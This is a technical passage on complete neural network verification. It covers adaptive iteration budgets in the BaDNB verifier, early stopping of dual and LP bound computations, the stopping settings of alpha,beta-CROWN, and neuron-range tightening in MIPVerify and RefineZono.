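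The longer runs also produced more subproblems than the 600-iteration runs, even though their bounds should be tighter. The increase was largest on Base, from 4,806 to 7,485. The switching test probably causes part of this. When the tight method is slower relative to Big-M, the branching gain has to fall further before the verifier switches, so the verifier uses Big-M on more of the tree. Unfinished searches may also contribute.

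Saddle Point was competitive on Base, where 1,000 of its iterations gave a lower mean time than 100 iterations of Active Set. On Wide and Deep it took at least twice as long as Active Set. De Palma and colleagues recommend it mainly when memory is short. This is more likely in branch and bound, because the GPU has to store the added constraints for every subproblem in a batch. On a network with two hidden layers of 7,000 neurons, tested without splitting, Active Set had room for only one extra constraint per neuron. Its bounds were then looser on average than Gurobi's with one such constraint, while Saddle Point's were tighter and took a fraction of Gurobi's time.

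In all of these runs, the tight method used the same number of iterations on every subproblem. The best number differed between networks, and harder properties needed more iterations than easier ones on the same network. De Palma and colleagues conclude that future verifiers will need to recognise in advance which properties require tight bounds, and suggest that a learned model could do this. A verifier can also use the progress of the search as a guide, and run more iterations on subproblems that are still unresolved after more splits.

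## Raising the number of dual iterations as the search goes deeper

The verifier BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound) uses the progress of the search in this way. De Palma and colleagues built it around Proximal, the dual solver from the fixed-bound experiment, and described it in the same 2021 paper. BaDNB bounds every subproblem with the triangle relaxation and changes only the number of iterations that Proximal runs. It starts with few iterations and adds more when splitting no longer raises the bounds quickly.

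Changing the number of dual iterations during a search cannot make a proof wrong, because the bound is valid after any iteration. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, the 2020 conference paper that introduced the solver, lists this property among the solver's main advantages.

### Why the best number of iterations changes

Each iteration of a dual solver tends to improve the bound less as the solver approaches the optimum of its relaxation, so a plot of the root's bound against the number of iterations rises steeply and then flattens. A simple policy is to pick a number near the bend, which De Palma and colleagues call the "knee point", and use it for the whole tree. Beyond that point, the verifier would do better to split than to keep iterating.

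Whether extra iterations are a better use of time than splitting depends on how much a split improves the bound. Splits also have diminishing returns, because the branching rule makes the most promising ones first. Suppose that doubling the iterations adds 0.06 to the bound. If a split near the root adds 0.2, the extra iterations are a poor use of time. Twenty levels down, where a split may add only 0.02, they could be worthwhile, and an iteration count chosen at the knee of the root's curve would then be too low.

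### The rule

BaDNB works from a list of iteration budgets, T₀ < T₁ < T₂ and so on. The procedure is as follows:

1. Bound every subproblem with T₀ iterations at first.
2. For each new subproblem p, update a moving average of the branching gain:

   i(p) = a·(bound of p − bound of its parent) + (1 − a)·i(parent), for some weight a between 0 and 1.

3. Take the first subproblem reached at depth 4 as a test case, and estimate its bound under each budget. Let Δ be the amount that the next budget adds to the current one, and c the ratio of their running times.
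4. In each batch, find the subproblem with the lowest bound. If its average gain i is below Δ/c, move to the next budget.

Suppose the budgets are 100, 200 and 400 iterations, and they give bounds of −0.50, −0.44 and −0.41 on the test subproblem. Going from 100 to 200 iterations improves the bound by 0.06 but doubles the computation, so the verifier makes this move once the branching gain drops below 0.03. Going from 200 to 400 improves the bound by only 0.03, so the gain has to drop below 0.015 first. Because each doubling improves the bound less than the one before, progress from splitting has to slow further before each new increase.

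De Palma and colleagues measure Δ at depth 4 because a measurement at the root would miss the effect of splits. Waiting until depth 4 also avoids raising the budget for easy properties. BaDNB processes at least 100 subproblems at a time, taking those with the lowest bounds, so in the first few rounds it splits every open subproblem. A property that it settles before depth 4 therefore takes at most 15 subproblems, all with the starting budget.

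The average gain in step 2 passes from parent to child, so each subproblem's average reflects its own branch of the tree. The rule uses the average of the subproblem with the lowest bound, where progress has been slowest. In the earlier example of unequal splits, which raise one child's bound by 0.1 and the other's by 0.4, the worst subproblem has gained only 0.1 at every step, well below the average of 0.25. BaDNB therefore raises the budget sooner than it would if it used the average over the whole tree.

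The budget then applies to the whole batch, which held between 100 and 1,600 subproblems before splitting, depending on the experiment. Running the same number of iterations on all of them suits a GPU, but one slow branch can force longer runs on hundreds of other subproblems. The batch contains the subproblems with the lowest bounds in the tree, so they are probably alike when many subproblems are open. When fewer are open than the batch can hold, it includes all of them, even those with bounds just below zero that a short run would settle.

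As printed, the rule also never lowers the number of iterations. If the verifier finishes the difficult part of the tree and moves to a part where splits work well, it still uses the higher number. Stratified bounding likewise never returns to the loose method within a subtree, but it keeps using that method in the rest of the tree, whereas an increase in BaDNB applies to every later subproblem.

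The printed formula uses the same budget for the parent's bound and the child's, but just after an increase, the parent's stored bound still comes from the smaller budget. Unless the verifier recomputes that bound, the first gains after the increase include the effect of the extra iterations as well as that of the split. This raises the moving average for a while, which delays the next increase.

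### Comparison with the tree-size test

The tree-size test can also choose between iteration budgets. In the paper on stratified bounding, De Palma and colleagues list extra iterations as one reason a tighter bound takes more computation, so two budgets for one solver can serve as the loose and the tight method. For large trees, the tree-size test switches when i < Δ/log2(c), whereas BaDNB switches when i < Δ/c. Since c is larger than log2(c), the tree-size test switches earlier on the same measurements. In the example with Δ = 0.06 and c = 2, it would switch at a gain of 0.06 and BaDNB at 0.03.

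The table gives both thresholds for several running-time ratios. The last column uses the tree-size formula to estimate how many times longer the loose method would take than the tight one to finish the tree that remains when BaDNB finally switches. De Palma and colleagues do not report these figures, which are derived from the two printed rules.

| Cost ratio c | BaDNB switches below | Tree-size test switches below | Loose time ÷ tight time at BaDNB's threshold |
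|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67Δ | 1.71Δ | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.50Δ | 1.00Δ | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25Δ | 0.50Δ | 4 |
| 8 | 0.13Δ | 0.33Δ | 32 |

The last column comes from counting the levels of splitting that the tight bound saves. At BaDNB's threshold, i = Δ/c, so the tight bound saves Δ/i = c levels. This makes the tree 2^c times smaller, but each bound takes c times as long. With c = 8, the net factor is 2^8/8 = 32.

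BaDNB's rule compares how quickly a split and a larger budget raise the bound in a single step. A split raises it by i in the time of one loose computation, and the larger budget raises it by Δ in the time of one tight computation, which takes c times as long. The rule chooses the larger budget when i is below Δ/c. But a split creates two children, and the verifier has to bound both. Counting both computations would raise the threshold to 2Δ/c. This equals the threshold of the tree-size test when c is 2 or 4 and differs from it by at most about 6% in between, so the omission of the second child explains nearly all of the disagreement for budgets that increase by factors of two to four. At higher values of c, the disagreement comes mainly from comparing single steps. The number of subproblems doubles with every level, so saving one level halves that number, while saving eight divides it by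 256. The rule doesn't account for this compounding.

Switching earlier may not be better. The tree-size test assumes that Δ stays constant down the tree. This is even more doubtful for two iteration counts of one solver than for two relaxations, because the bounds from both counts approach the same optimum. Proximal starts each child from its parent's multipliers, so by depth 10 a search with 100 iterations per subproblem has already made about 1,100 updates along that branch. The splits change the problem at each level, but much of the earlier work carries over. Doubling the iterations may then tighten the bound much less than it did at depth 4, in which case the tree-size test would overestimate the saving. BaDNB's lower threshold partly compensates for this. The published experiments with the tree-size test switch between relaxations, so they don't show which rule chooses iteration counts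 better.

### What adaptive iterations added to BaDNB

BaDNB differs from BaBSR with Proximal in several ways, and De Palma and colleagues measured most of the changes one after another on the OVAL properties. They first changed the branching rule to Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which uses quick scores to pick up to two candidate ReLUs per layer and computes one-pass bounds on both children of each candidate. FSB then splits the ReLU whose worse child has the highest bound.

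The next two changes concern the neurons' ranges [l, u]. BaDNB computes them with the better of CROWN and the method of Wong and Kolter, and only once, at the root, instead of after every split.

Each row of the table adds one change to the row above. The cells give timeouts, mean time and mean number of subproblems, under the same one-hour limit.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
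| BaBSR with Proximal | 20%; 809 s; 166,478 | 10%; 499 s; 80,704 | 3%; 207 s; 18,140 |
| FSB branching | 11%; 527 s; 94,959 | 6%; 246 s; 21,429 | 0%; 31.5 s; 1,704 |
| Tighter ranges, updated after every split | 7%; 385 s; 56,824 | 6%; 248 s; 15,750 | 0%; 18.0 s; 490 |
| Ranges computed only at the root | 7%; 329 s; 97,219 | 6%; 230 s; 43,953 | 0%; 11.4 s; 534 |
| Adaptive iterations (BaDNB) | 7%; 309 s; 38,497 | 4%; 166 s; 11,259 | 0%; 10.5 s; 368 |

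Adaptive iterations cut the mean time by 6% on Base, 28% on Wide and 8% on Deep. De Palma and colleagues report a 40% reduction on Wide, but their mean time fell from 230.3 to 165.5 s, which is a 28% reduction. The 40% probably comes from the speedup, since the verifier became 1.39 times as fast.

BaDNB had two fewer timeouts on Wide, which alone lowers the mean by 72 s, more than the whole improvement of 65 s. The total time on solved properties rose from about 1,430 to 2,150 s, an increase that the two newly solved properties could account for by themselves. The result on Wide is therefore evidence that longer runs can settle a few hard properties within the hour, but it provides little evidence about the other 94.

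On Base, both versions timed out on seven properties, which add 252 s to each mean and make the improvement on the others look smaller. Without them, the mean time per solved property fell by about a quarter, from 83 to 62 s. This drop is better evidence than the 6% difference in the overall means that the rule helps on ordinary properties.

Subproblem counts fell by 60% on Base and 74% on Wide, but part of that drop comes from searches that timed out, whose counts reflect how fast subproblems were processed rather than how well they were pruned. No searches timed out on Deep, where BaDNB needed 31% fewer subproblems but spent about a third more time on each, so it took 8% less time overall.

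Averaged over the whole search, BaDNB spent 2.4 times as long per subproblem as the fixed-budget version on Base and 2.8 times as long on Wide. The fixed version presumably ran 100 iterations, as in the fixed-bound experiment, so BaDNB must have run well over 100 on many subproblems. De Palma and colleagues do not give the list of budgets or the weight in the moving average, so the gain on Base could come partly from a starting budget below 100, which would speed up easy subproblems, and not only from longer runs on hard ones. The batch size may also differ between the two versions.

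FSB alone accounts for more than half of BaDNB's total reduction in mean time relative to BaBSR on every network, and for about 90% on Deep. Adaptive iterations account for 4% on Base, 19% on Wide and less than 1% on Deep. These shares depend on the order in which the changes were added, since the iteration rule came last, when there was less time left to save. A better branching rule also makes extra iterations less necessary, because it keeps the branching gain high for longer.

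Computing the ranges only at the root affects the iteration rule more directly, through the time ratio c. It cut the time per subproblem by about half on Base and two thirds on Wide. In a verifier that still updates the ranges, doubling the iterations would therefore make a subproblem take at most about 1.5 times as long on Base and 1.3 times as long on Wide. With the ranges fixed, the ratio is closer to 2. The same solver can therefore be worth running for more iterations in one verifier than in another, and c has to include the time for everything the verifier does on a subproblem.

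Fixed ranges also limit what the extra iterations can achieve. The triangle of each ReLU depends on l and u, so wider ranges give a looser relaxation with a lower optimum. More iterations bring the bound closer to this optimum but cannot raise it above that. On Wide, the number of subproblems nearly tripled when the verifier stopped updating the ranges, although the search became slightly faster.

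De Palma and colleagues also tested BaDNB on two larger CIFAR-10 networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs. It took 211 and 667 s on average, compared with 842 and 1,249 s for BaBSR with Proximal. BaDNB included all the changes together, so this comparison does not show the effect of adaptive iterations alone on these networks.

### Adaptive bounding in later verifiers

OVAL's verifier kept BaDNB's branching rule, FSB, in its next competition entry but changed how it adapts the bounds. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) describes an entry that uses FSB on networks with medium or large inputs and chooses adaptively between two bounding methods. One is the method from *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which works on the triangle relaxation, like Proximal. It builds the constraints from splits into linear bound propagation and improves the bound by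 gradient steps. The other is Active Set, which is used for harder properties. The description doesn't mention changing the number of iterations, and the OVAL research group's guide to its public code covers switching between methods but not BaDNB's iteration rule.

One likely reason for the change is that extra iterations soon bring the bound close to the optimum of the triangle relaxation, while Active Set can produce tighter bounds than that optimum. The published results don't show how much this matters. On Wide, BaDNB averaged 166 s with the triangle relaxation alone, and the stratified search with Active Set averaged 163 s. BaDNB was faster on Base (309 s against 415 s) and Deep (10.5 s against 200 s). Branching probably explains much of the difference, since the stratified search used BaBSR's older branching rule and FSB greatly improved the other results. The competition entry combined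 the better branching with the tighter relaxation.

Some recent work adapts other parts of the search. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents ABONN, which takes its bounds from an existing verifier but visits subproblems in a different order, favouring those that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. Combining this order with BaDNB's rule would take some adjustment, because the lowest bound in a batch would no longer be the lowest in the whole tree. König's *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025) has a chapter on deciding during a run when to terminate a branch-and-bound verifier.

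BaDNB sets its iteration budget before the solver starts on a batch, but the right number of iterations can differ between subproblems in the same batch. One may have a positive bound after ten iterations, while another makes no useful progress after a hundred. To tell them apart, the verifier has to check the bounds while the solver is running.

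## Stopping a bound computation before it converges

A dual solver's bound is valid after every iteration, so the verifier can stop a run once further iterations would barely tighten it. The bound is valid because weak duality holds for every allowed setting of the multipliers, not only the best one.

### Why every iteration gives a valid bound

Suppose the verifier minimizes f(x) over a box, subject to a constraint g(x) ≤ 0 such as the one that a split adds. The solver moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and computes

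d(λ) = min f(x) + λ·g(x), over all x in the box.

At any x that satisfies the constraint, g(x) is zero or negative, so the added term cannot raise the objective above f(x). The minimum that defines d(λ) also includes points that violate the constraint, and adding points cannot raise a minimum. Therefore, for any λ, d(λ) is at most the constrained minimum of f.

The function f(x) = x + 0.5 on [−1, 1], with a split that requires x ≥ 0, has a true minimum of 0.5. Writing the constraint as −x ≤ 0 gives the bound d(λ) = 0.5 − |1 − λ|, which is −0.5 at λ = 0, 0.1 at λ = 0.6 and 0.5 at λ = 1. A solver that starts at 0 and moves towards 1 can stop at 0.6, because a positive bound already proves the subproblem. Overshooting to λ = 3 gives −1.5, which is still a valid bound but too loose to prove the subproblem.

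Real verifiers adjust thousands of such values at once. Ferrari and colleagues show that their bound is sound for all slopes α between 0 and 1 and all non-negative multipliers on the split and multi-neuron constraints. After each gradient step, their solver moves any out-of-range value back into its range. The minimum over x must also be exact, since an approximate one could be too high. Over a box of radius ε around an input x0, the linear function a·x + c has the exact minimum a·x0 − ε·Σ|aᵢ| + c, which can be computed directly.

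This argument assumes exact arithmetic. Stopping early often leaves a bound only just above zero, where a rounding error could change its sign. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) presents GPUPoly, a verifier that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This more than doubles the number of floating-point operations. Requiring the bound to exceed a small positive margin instead of zero takes no extra computation, but it doesn't give the same guarantee.

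### When to stop

The simplest case is when the bound becomes positive. Only its sign matters, so the verifier can drop the subproblem without tightening the bound further.

Ferrari and colleagues run the network on the corner of the input box that minimizes the linear bound from the backward pass. If the output is negative, the property is false and the whole search ends. The corner doesn't have to satisfy the splits of the current subproblem, because any input in the original region with a negative output is a counterexample.

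De Palma and colleagues take their candidate counterexample from the solver's last inner minimization. When BaBSR used an LP solver, the candidate was the exact minimizer of the relaxation. A dual solver that has not converged gives a less promising candidate. The verifier may then miss a counterexample, but it can't report a false one, because it checks the candidate on the network itself.

Splits can also contradict each other. Suppose one ReLU has the input x − 0.5 and is active, while another has the input x + 0.5 and is inactive. Then x must be at least 0.5 and at most −0.5, so the subproblem contains no inputs. If both constraints have the same multiplier λ, the terms they add sum to λ(0.5 − x) + λ(x + 0.5) = λ. The solver can raise the lower bound without limit by increasing λ, so the bound eventually turns positive.

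The verifier can sometimes detect the contradiction sooner by also computing an upper bound on the maximum of f. If f ranges from −5 to −3 over the box, the lower bound is −5 + λ and the upper bound is −3 − λ. Once λ passes 1, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which proves that the subproblem is empty. With the lower bound alone, the verifier would have to continue until λ passes 5 and that bound becomes positive.

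De Palma and colleagues tried this check in BaBSR with Proximal on the OVAL properties. The mean number of subproblems fell by 12% on Base, 16% on Wide and 15% on Deep, but mean times rose by 2%, 5% and 13% because each subproblem needed a second bound. Some of the drop in subproblems may come from slower searches that reached the time limit. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear bounds that the verifier already computes at every layer to cut infeasible parts out of the input region, so it needs no separate optimization run.

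The remaining reason to stop is that the bound has stalled. If the bound is still negative and no longer improving, the solver is probably close to the optimum of its relaxation, and the verifier has to split the subproblem or use a tighter relaxation.

### Two runs with a budget of 100 iterations

The table follows two invented runs, with the verifier checking the bound every ten iterations.

| Iteration | Run A | Run B |
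|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| 20 | −0.15 | −0.26 |
| 30 | +0.02 | −0.21 |
| 40 | stopped | −0.20 |
| 50 | | −0.20 |

Run A proves its subproblem at iteration 30 and saves 70 iterations. A fixed budget of 20 would have stopped it at a bound of −0.15 and forced the verifier to split. Two children with 20 iterations each would take 40 iterations, whereas run A needed only ten more. An early exit therefore makes a generous budget less wasteful, although the verifier still has to choose the budget in advance.

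Run B levels off at −0.20. If the verifier allows ten iterations without improvement, it stops at iteration 50 and splits. It could have stopped sooner by projecting the bound forward. The bound gained 0.19 and then 0.05 over successive blocks of ten iterations, so the second gain was about a quarter of the first. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate after iteration 30, they add up to about 0.02 more and the run ends near −0.19, far from a proof. Such a projection relies on very few measurements, so it would need a wide margin.

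### How a stall test can fail

A bound can stop improving because the solver's steps are too large. If the earlier example used f(x) = x + 0.3, then d(λ) would be 0.3 − |1 − λ|. A solver with a fixed step of 0.8 that reached λ = 0.6 would then alternate between 0.6 and 1.4, where the bound is −0.1. A stall test would stop the solver here, although a smaller step would bring λ closer to 1 and prove the subproblem.

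Solvers usually shrink their steps during a run to avoid this. The MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN multiplies the step size by 0.98 after each iteration by default, so the step shrinks by only 18% over ten iterations and takes about 34 to halve. A test that stops a run after ten iterations without improvement may therefore end it before the steps are small enough to improve the bound.

A stall test can also stop a run too late. If it counts any improvement as progress, it will never stop a run that gains 0.0001 per iteration, which would take 100 iterations to raise the bound from −0.20 to −0.19. A better test would compare the recent gain with what a split usually adds, much as BaDNB does when it chooses between budgets.

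Stopping at a stall also affects the child subproblems, which start from their parent's multipliers. The other exits leave no children. If the parent stopped 40 useful iterations too soon, its two children may each have to make up for them, for a total of 80. Some of the parent's extra iterations would have been wasted anyway, because the split changes the problem.

Early exits can also distort the measured branching gain. If a parent's bound computation stops too soon, its bound is looser than it should be, so its children seem to gain more from the split and a rule based on branching gain escalates later. If the verifier averages gains over the whole search, a child that stops at +0.02 makes the average too low because its full gain isn't counted, and the rule escalates sooner.

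A subproblem with no unstable ReLU left cannot be split further, so a complete verifier has to let the solver converge or use an exact method.

### Settings in α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN took first place in the 2026 verification competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Before branching, it can improve the slopes α by gradient steps, a method called α-CROWN. During branch and bound, it uses β-CROWN, which also adjusts multipliers β on the split constraints.

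Its bounding library is auto_LiRPA, whose *Bound Options* documentation describes the stopping tests. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists the defaults of the MATLAB interface to the full verifier. The table combines the two, using the "latest" auto_LiRPA documentation as of June 2026 and MATLAB R2026a.

| Setting | Library default | MATLAB R2026a default |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN iterations before branching | not listed | 100 |
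| β-CROWN iterations during branch and bound | not listed | 50 |
| Patience (iterations without improvement) | 10 | 10 |
| Point in the run after which it saves the best bound | halfway | halfway |
| Stop when the bound passes a threshold | off | not listed |
| Drop labels that CROWN has already proved | not listed | off |
| Subproblems per batch | not listed | 64 |

The library's default stopping test always returns "false", so a positive bound does not end a run unless the calling program supplies another test. One ready-made test checks the smallest bound over all of a subproblem's specifications, so for robustness against nine wrong labels, all nine bounds must pass the threshold. The threshold setting is a library default, so we can't infer from it that α,β-CROWN itself ignores positive bounds.

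Because a bound can fall from one iteration to the next, auto_LiRPA keeps the best bound along with the slopes and multipliers that produced it. By default, it starts saving only in the second half of the run, which MathWorks says is to save time. If the best bound came earlier, the verifier may keep a slightly looser one, which is still valid.

The option to drop labels once they are ruled out lets the computation stop even earlier. If CROWN's single pass rules out six of nine wrong labels, α-CROWN only needs to tighten the bounds for the other three.

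Published configurations often depart from the defaults. MathWorks reproduces one for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, that allows only ten iterations each for α-CROWN and β-CROWN. A stall test with a patience of ten could hardly shorten such runs. For a power-grid benchmark, zhouxingshi's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml* sets the patience to 200 but allows only 200 α-CROWN and 50 β-CROWN iterations, so the stall test can't save any time.

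The same file sets "pruning_in_iteration" to false. As its name suggests, this option controls whether the verifier removes proved subproblems while the solver is still running. Neither auto_LiRPA's documentation nor the MATLAB reference gives its default. Pruning is probably on by default, since otherwise there would be little reason to turn it off. But this is weak evidence, because the file also sets some options to the defaults in the table, such as the 50 β-CROWN iterations.

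### Removing finished subproblems from a batch

According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. The solver updates the whole batch together. If a subproblem is only marked as proved, its slopes and multipliers stay in the arrays, and every later iteration computes its bound again. To save that time, the verifier has to remove the subproblem from the batch.

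Suppose a batch holds 1,000 subproblems. The solver proves 600 of them by iteration 20 and another 300 by iteration 40, and the last 100 use the full budget of 100. If all 1,000 stay in the batch, the solver performs 100,000 subproblem updates. If the verifier removes each one as soon as the solver proves it, the total is

600·20 + 300·40 + 100·100 = 34,000.

The time saved is usually smaller than this. Removing finished subproblems means copying the rest into smaller arrays, and small batches make poor use of a GPU. If an iteration took the same time for any batch size, removal would save nothing, because the slowest subproblems would still need all 100 iterations. The saving is largest when the batch fills the GPU and many subproblems finish early, so it makes sense to wait until a sizeable share has finished before shrinking the batch.

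### Stopping early for single neurons in GPUPoly

GPUPoly applies the same idea to the ranges [l, u] of individual neurons. It uses DeepPoly's form of linear bound propagation, without splitting. Each step back through a layer, called a back-substitution, gives a possible range for the neuron's input.

GPUPoly stops back-substitution for a neuron once zero is no longer strictly inside the neuron's range. The relaxation is then exact for that ReLU, so a narrower range would not improve it. According to Müller and colleagues, the final result is the same as with complete back-substitution.

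The procedure for each layer of ReLUs is as follows:

1. Use interval bounds to get a first range for every neuron, and set aside those whose sign is already certain.
2. Copy the rows of the remaining neurons into a smaller matrix, along with a list of their original positions.
3. Substitute back through the network, recompute the ranges regularly and remove the rows of neurons whose sign becomes certain.
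4. Put the final ranges back in their original positions and update the interval bounds of later layers.

On the GPU, a separate thread checks each row. The threads then use a parallel running count of the unfinished rows to copy those rows into a new matrix without gaps. Müller and colleagues say this takes negligible time compared with back-substitution, even when no neuron finishes early.

The GPUPoly experiments include no run with early termination switched off, but they do include networks with the same architecture and different training. For ResNet18, which has 558,000 neurons, the median runtime was 397 s with ordinary adversarial training. With DiffAI training, which makes networks easier to verify, it was 16.9 ms, about 23,000 times faster. For the smaller ResNetTiny, the medians were 11.7 s and 4.03 ms, a ratio of about 2,900.

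Complete back-substitution needs the same matrix products whatever the weights are, so early termination probably accounts for most of these differences. The DiffAI networks were also tested with much larger perturbations (8/255 instead of 1/500), which should have made early termination harder. Networks trained this way have relatively few unstable ReLUs, and most of their neurons need little or no back-substitution.

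On the networks trained for verification, early termination usually succeeded, but when it failed, the runtime could be orders of magnitude above the median. Runtimes on the other networks were roughly normally distributed. Early termination therefore makes typical properties much faster to verify but does not speed up the slowest ones.

### Stopping an LP solver

An LP solver that uses the dual simplex method can also stop once its bound is positive. After it finds a feasible dual point, it moves from one such point to another without lowering the dual objective. By weak duality, the objective is a valid lower bound at every step. For verification, a user can set the solver's objective cutoff to zero, which makes it stop when the bound passes that value.

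The primal simplex method moves between feasible points of the relaxation instead. The value of f at these points lies at or above the relaxation's minimum, so it isn't a lower bound, and a positive value doesn't prove the subproblem. A negative value shows that this relaxation cannot prove the subproblem, so the verifier may as well split.

When De Palma and colleagues compared bounding methods without splitting, limiting Gurobi's time made its bounds much worse but hardly shortened its runs. They used a network with the same architecture as Wide, trained against perturbations of 8/255 and tested at 12/255. Gurobi solved nine linear programs per image, one for each wrong label, and started each from the solution of the previous one. The time-limited version stopped at the first dual simplex iteration after the total time exceeded what Proximal needed for 400 iterations on a GPU. Because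 each dual simplex iteration takes so long, Gurobi could run well past the limit before stopping.

A time limit can end a run even when the bound is about to turn positive. An objective cutoff of zero, which the experiment did not test, would not have lost any proofs, because it stops a run only after the solver has proved the subproblem. But a cutoff can't shorten runs whose bound never reaches zero, and slow iterations would still delay the exit from the runs it does stop.

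## Calling LP and MILP solvers on what propagation leaves undecided

LP and MILP solvers are slow, so verifiers usually save them for what faster bounding methods leave undecided. The undecided part may be the sign of a single neuron's input, a subproblem in the search tree, or the whole verification problem. Solving for single neurons doesn't verify the network's property by itself, but it makes a later MILP or search smaller.

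### How neuron ranges affect a MILP

The MILP encoding has one binary variable per unstable ReLU. When the verifier proves the sign of a ReLU's input, it removes that ReLU's variable and halves the number of combinations the solver may have to examine.

Narrower ranges also help with neurons that remain unstable, because l and u determine the triangle relaxation from which the solver starts. In the two-neuron example, both inputs lie in [−2, 2] and the LP bound is c − 3. If the computed ranges were [−4, 4] instead, each upper line would be y ≤ z/2 + 2 and the bound would fall to c − 5. The solver would then need more branching to reach the same result.

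Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured this effect with their verifier, MIPVerify. They used an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained for provable robustness, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. When they computed the ranges separately for each image and its allowed perturbations, the solver took an average of 0.08 s and 1.9 nodes to solve the final MILP. When they used ranges valid for every possible image, it needed 56 s and 650 nodes. Both versions imposed the same perturbation limit in the final MILP, so the difference comes from the ranges.

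Loose ranges in one layer also loosen the ranges of later layers. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, point out that this matters most for controllers, because a single MILP may cover several time steps and the ranges have to pass through all of them.

### Progressive bound tightening in MIPVerify

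Computing a neuron's range with an LP solver takes two LPs, one for each end. Tjeng and colleagues avoid many of them because a narrower range no longer improves the encoding once the neuron's sign is known. Their procedure for each ReLU is as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on the ReLU's input with interval arithmetic. If it is zero or negative, the ReLU always outputs zero, so stop.
2. Compute a lower bound in the same way. If it is zero or positive, the ReLU always copies its input, so stop.
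3. Otherwise, repeat both steps with the next slower method, keeping the best bounds found so far.
4. If the sign is still unknown after the last method, give the ReLU a binary variable.

Suppose interval arithmetic gives one neuron the range [−6, −1] and another the range [−3, 5]. The verifier runs the LP solver only on the second neuron. The solver might narrow that neuron's range to [0.5, 4], which removes its binary variable. In the first layer, the verifier needs only interval arithmetic, which is exact there because the pixels vary independently.

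Similarly, the verifier drops a label if the upper bound on its score is below the lower bound on another label's score, because that label cannot have the highest score. On the MNIST network above, this eliminated 6.6 labels per image on average.

Stopping early leaves some stable neurons with wide ranges. Interval bounds in later layers are then looser, so more neurons there may need an LP. But the final MILP should be no weaker, because each LP uses the constraints of all earlier layers, including the exact equations for stable ReLUs.

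The reported ablation fits this reasoning. When the verifier skipped the interval step and went straight to LPs, the mean time per image rose from 3.52 to 7.77 s. Nearly all of the increase came from computing ranges, which took 7.66 s instead of 3.44 s. The solver explored 1.9 nodes on average in both versions, so the interval step saved time without making the MILP harder.

The saving looks large partly because range computation accounts for 98% of the total time on this network. A network with the same architecture but ordinary adversarial training averaged 546 unstable ReLUs instead of 121, and verification took 136 s. The solver explored about 750 nodes per image for that network, so faster range computation would probably save a smaller share of the time.

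These experiments used no method slower than LP to compute the ranges. The procedure can also go on to solve a MILP that includes every layer up to the neuron, which gives the neuron's exact range if the solver finishes. MILP tightening is the software's documented default, with a limit of 20 s per solve for two common solvers (MIPVerify's *Single Image* page). If a solve reaches the limit, the verifier keeps the tighter of the interval bound and the best bound the solver has proved, according to MIPVerify's *Core Operations* page. If the solve fails for another reason, the verifier warns the user and keeps the interval bound. A failed solve therefore leaves a range that is looser but still valid, and perhaps an unnecessary binary variable.

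Even with a time limit on each solve, the total time can be long. With 121 undecided neurons and two solves for each, a limit of 20 s allows 81 minutes of range computation before the final MILP starts. Slower methods also do not always help, as an example published with MIPVerify shows. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes one MNIST image's label to a chosen one, on a network with 60 ReLUs. The final MILP took 52 s and 3,276 nodes with interval ranges, and 43 s and 2,020 nodes with LP ranges. Both versions had 60 binary variables, so the LPs fixed no signs and could help only by narrowing the ranges. According to the accompanying text, MILP ranges did not reduce the final solving time. A single image is weak evidence, since small changes to a MILP can change the solver's search.

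### Refining selected neurons in RefineZono

*Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced RefineZono, which limits both the time per solve and the number of neurons that get the full time limit. RefineZono starts from DeepZ, a propagation method that encloses the neurons' values in a zonotope, where each value is a constant plus a weighted sum of noise terms between −1 and 1. Several neurons can share a noise term, so the zonotope represents dependences between neurons that interval bounds ignore.

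DeepZ encloses the graph of each unstable ReLU in a parallelogram, which is smaller when the neuron's range is narrower. RefineZono uses a solver to narrow the ranges before it computes the parallelograms:

1. Pass the zonotope through the next linear layer and compute each neuron's range.
2. Set aside neurons whose input cannot be positive. Rank the others by the width of their range and by the total size of their outgoing weights, and add the two ranks.
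3. Refine the ranges of the best-ranked neurons with a solver, under a fixed time limit for each solve.
4. Refine a further group under a shorter limit, set as a fraction of the average time that the first group took.
5. Pass the refined ranges through the ReLUs and continue with the next layer.

RefineZono uses exact MILPs in the early layers and LPs in later ones, because a MILP for a later neuron contains the unstable ReLUs of all earlier layers. On fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues used MILPs for layers 2 to 4, with a limit of 1 s per solve, and the second group got half the first group's average time. On convolutional networks, they refined only the fully connected layers, with limits of 10 or 15 s. When a solve reaches its limit, RefineZono uses the best bound the solver has proved so far.

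RefineZono also refines neurons that are already known to be active, which MIPVerify would skip. In the paper's example with two inputs, the MILP raises the lower bound of an active neuron from 0.5 to 1 and that of an unstable neuron from −1.5 to −1. LPs in the next layer then give a lower bound of 3.25 on the output for the right label and an upper bound of 3 on the other output, which proves the property. The corresponding bounds from DeepZ alone are 1.65 and 3.6, which are too loose to prove it.

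To test the ranking, Singh and colleagues reversed it on a nine-layer MNIST network, giving the most solver time to the neurons ranked least important. The average runtime barely changed, and RefineZono certified two fewer images. The effect may be small partly because their settings appear to refine every candidate in either case, so the ranking only decides which ones get the longer time limit.

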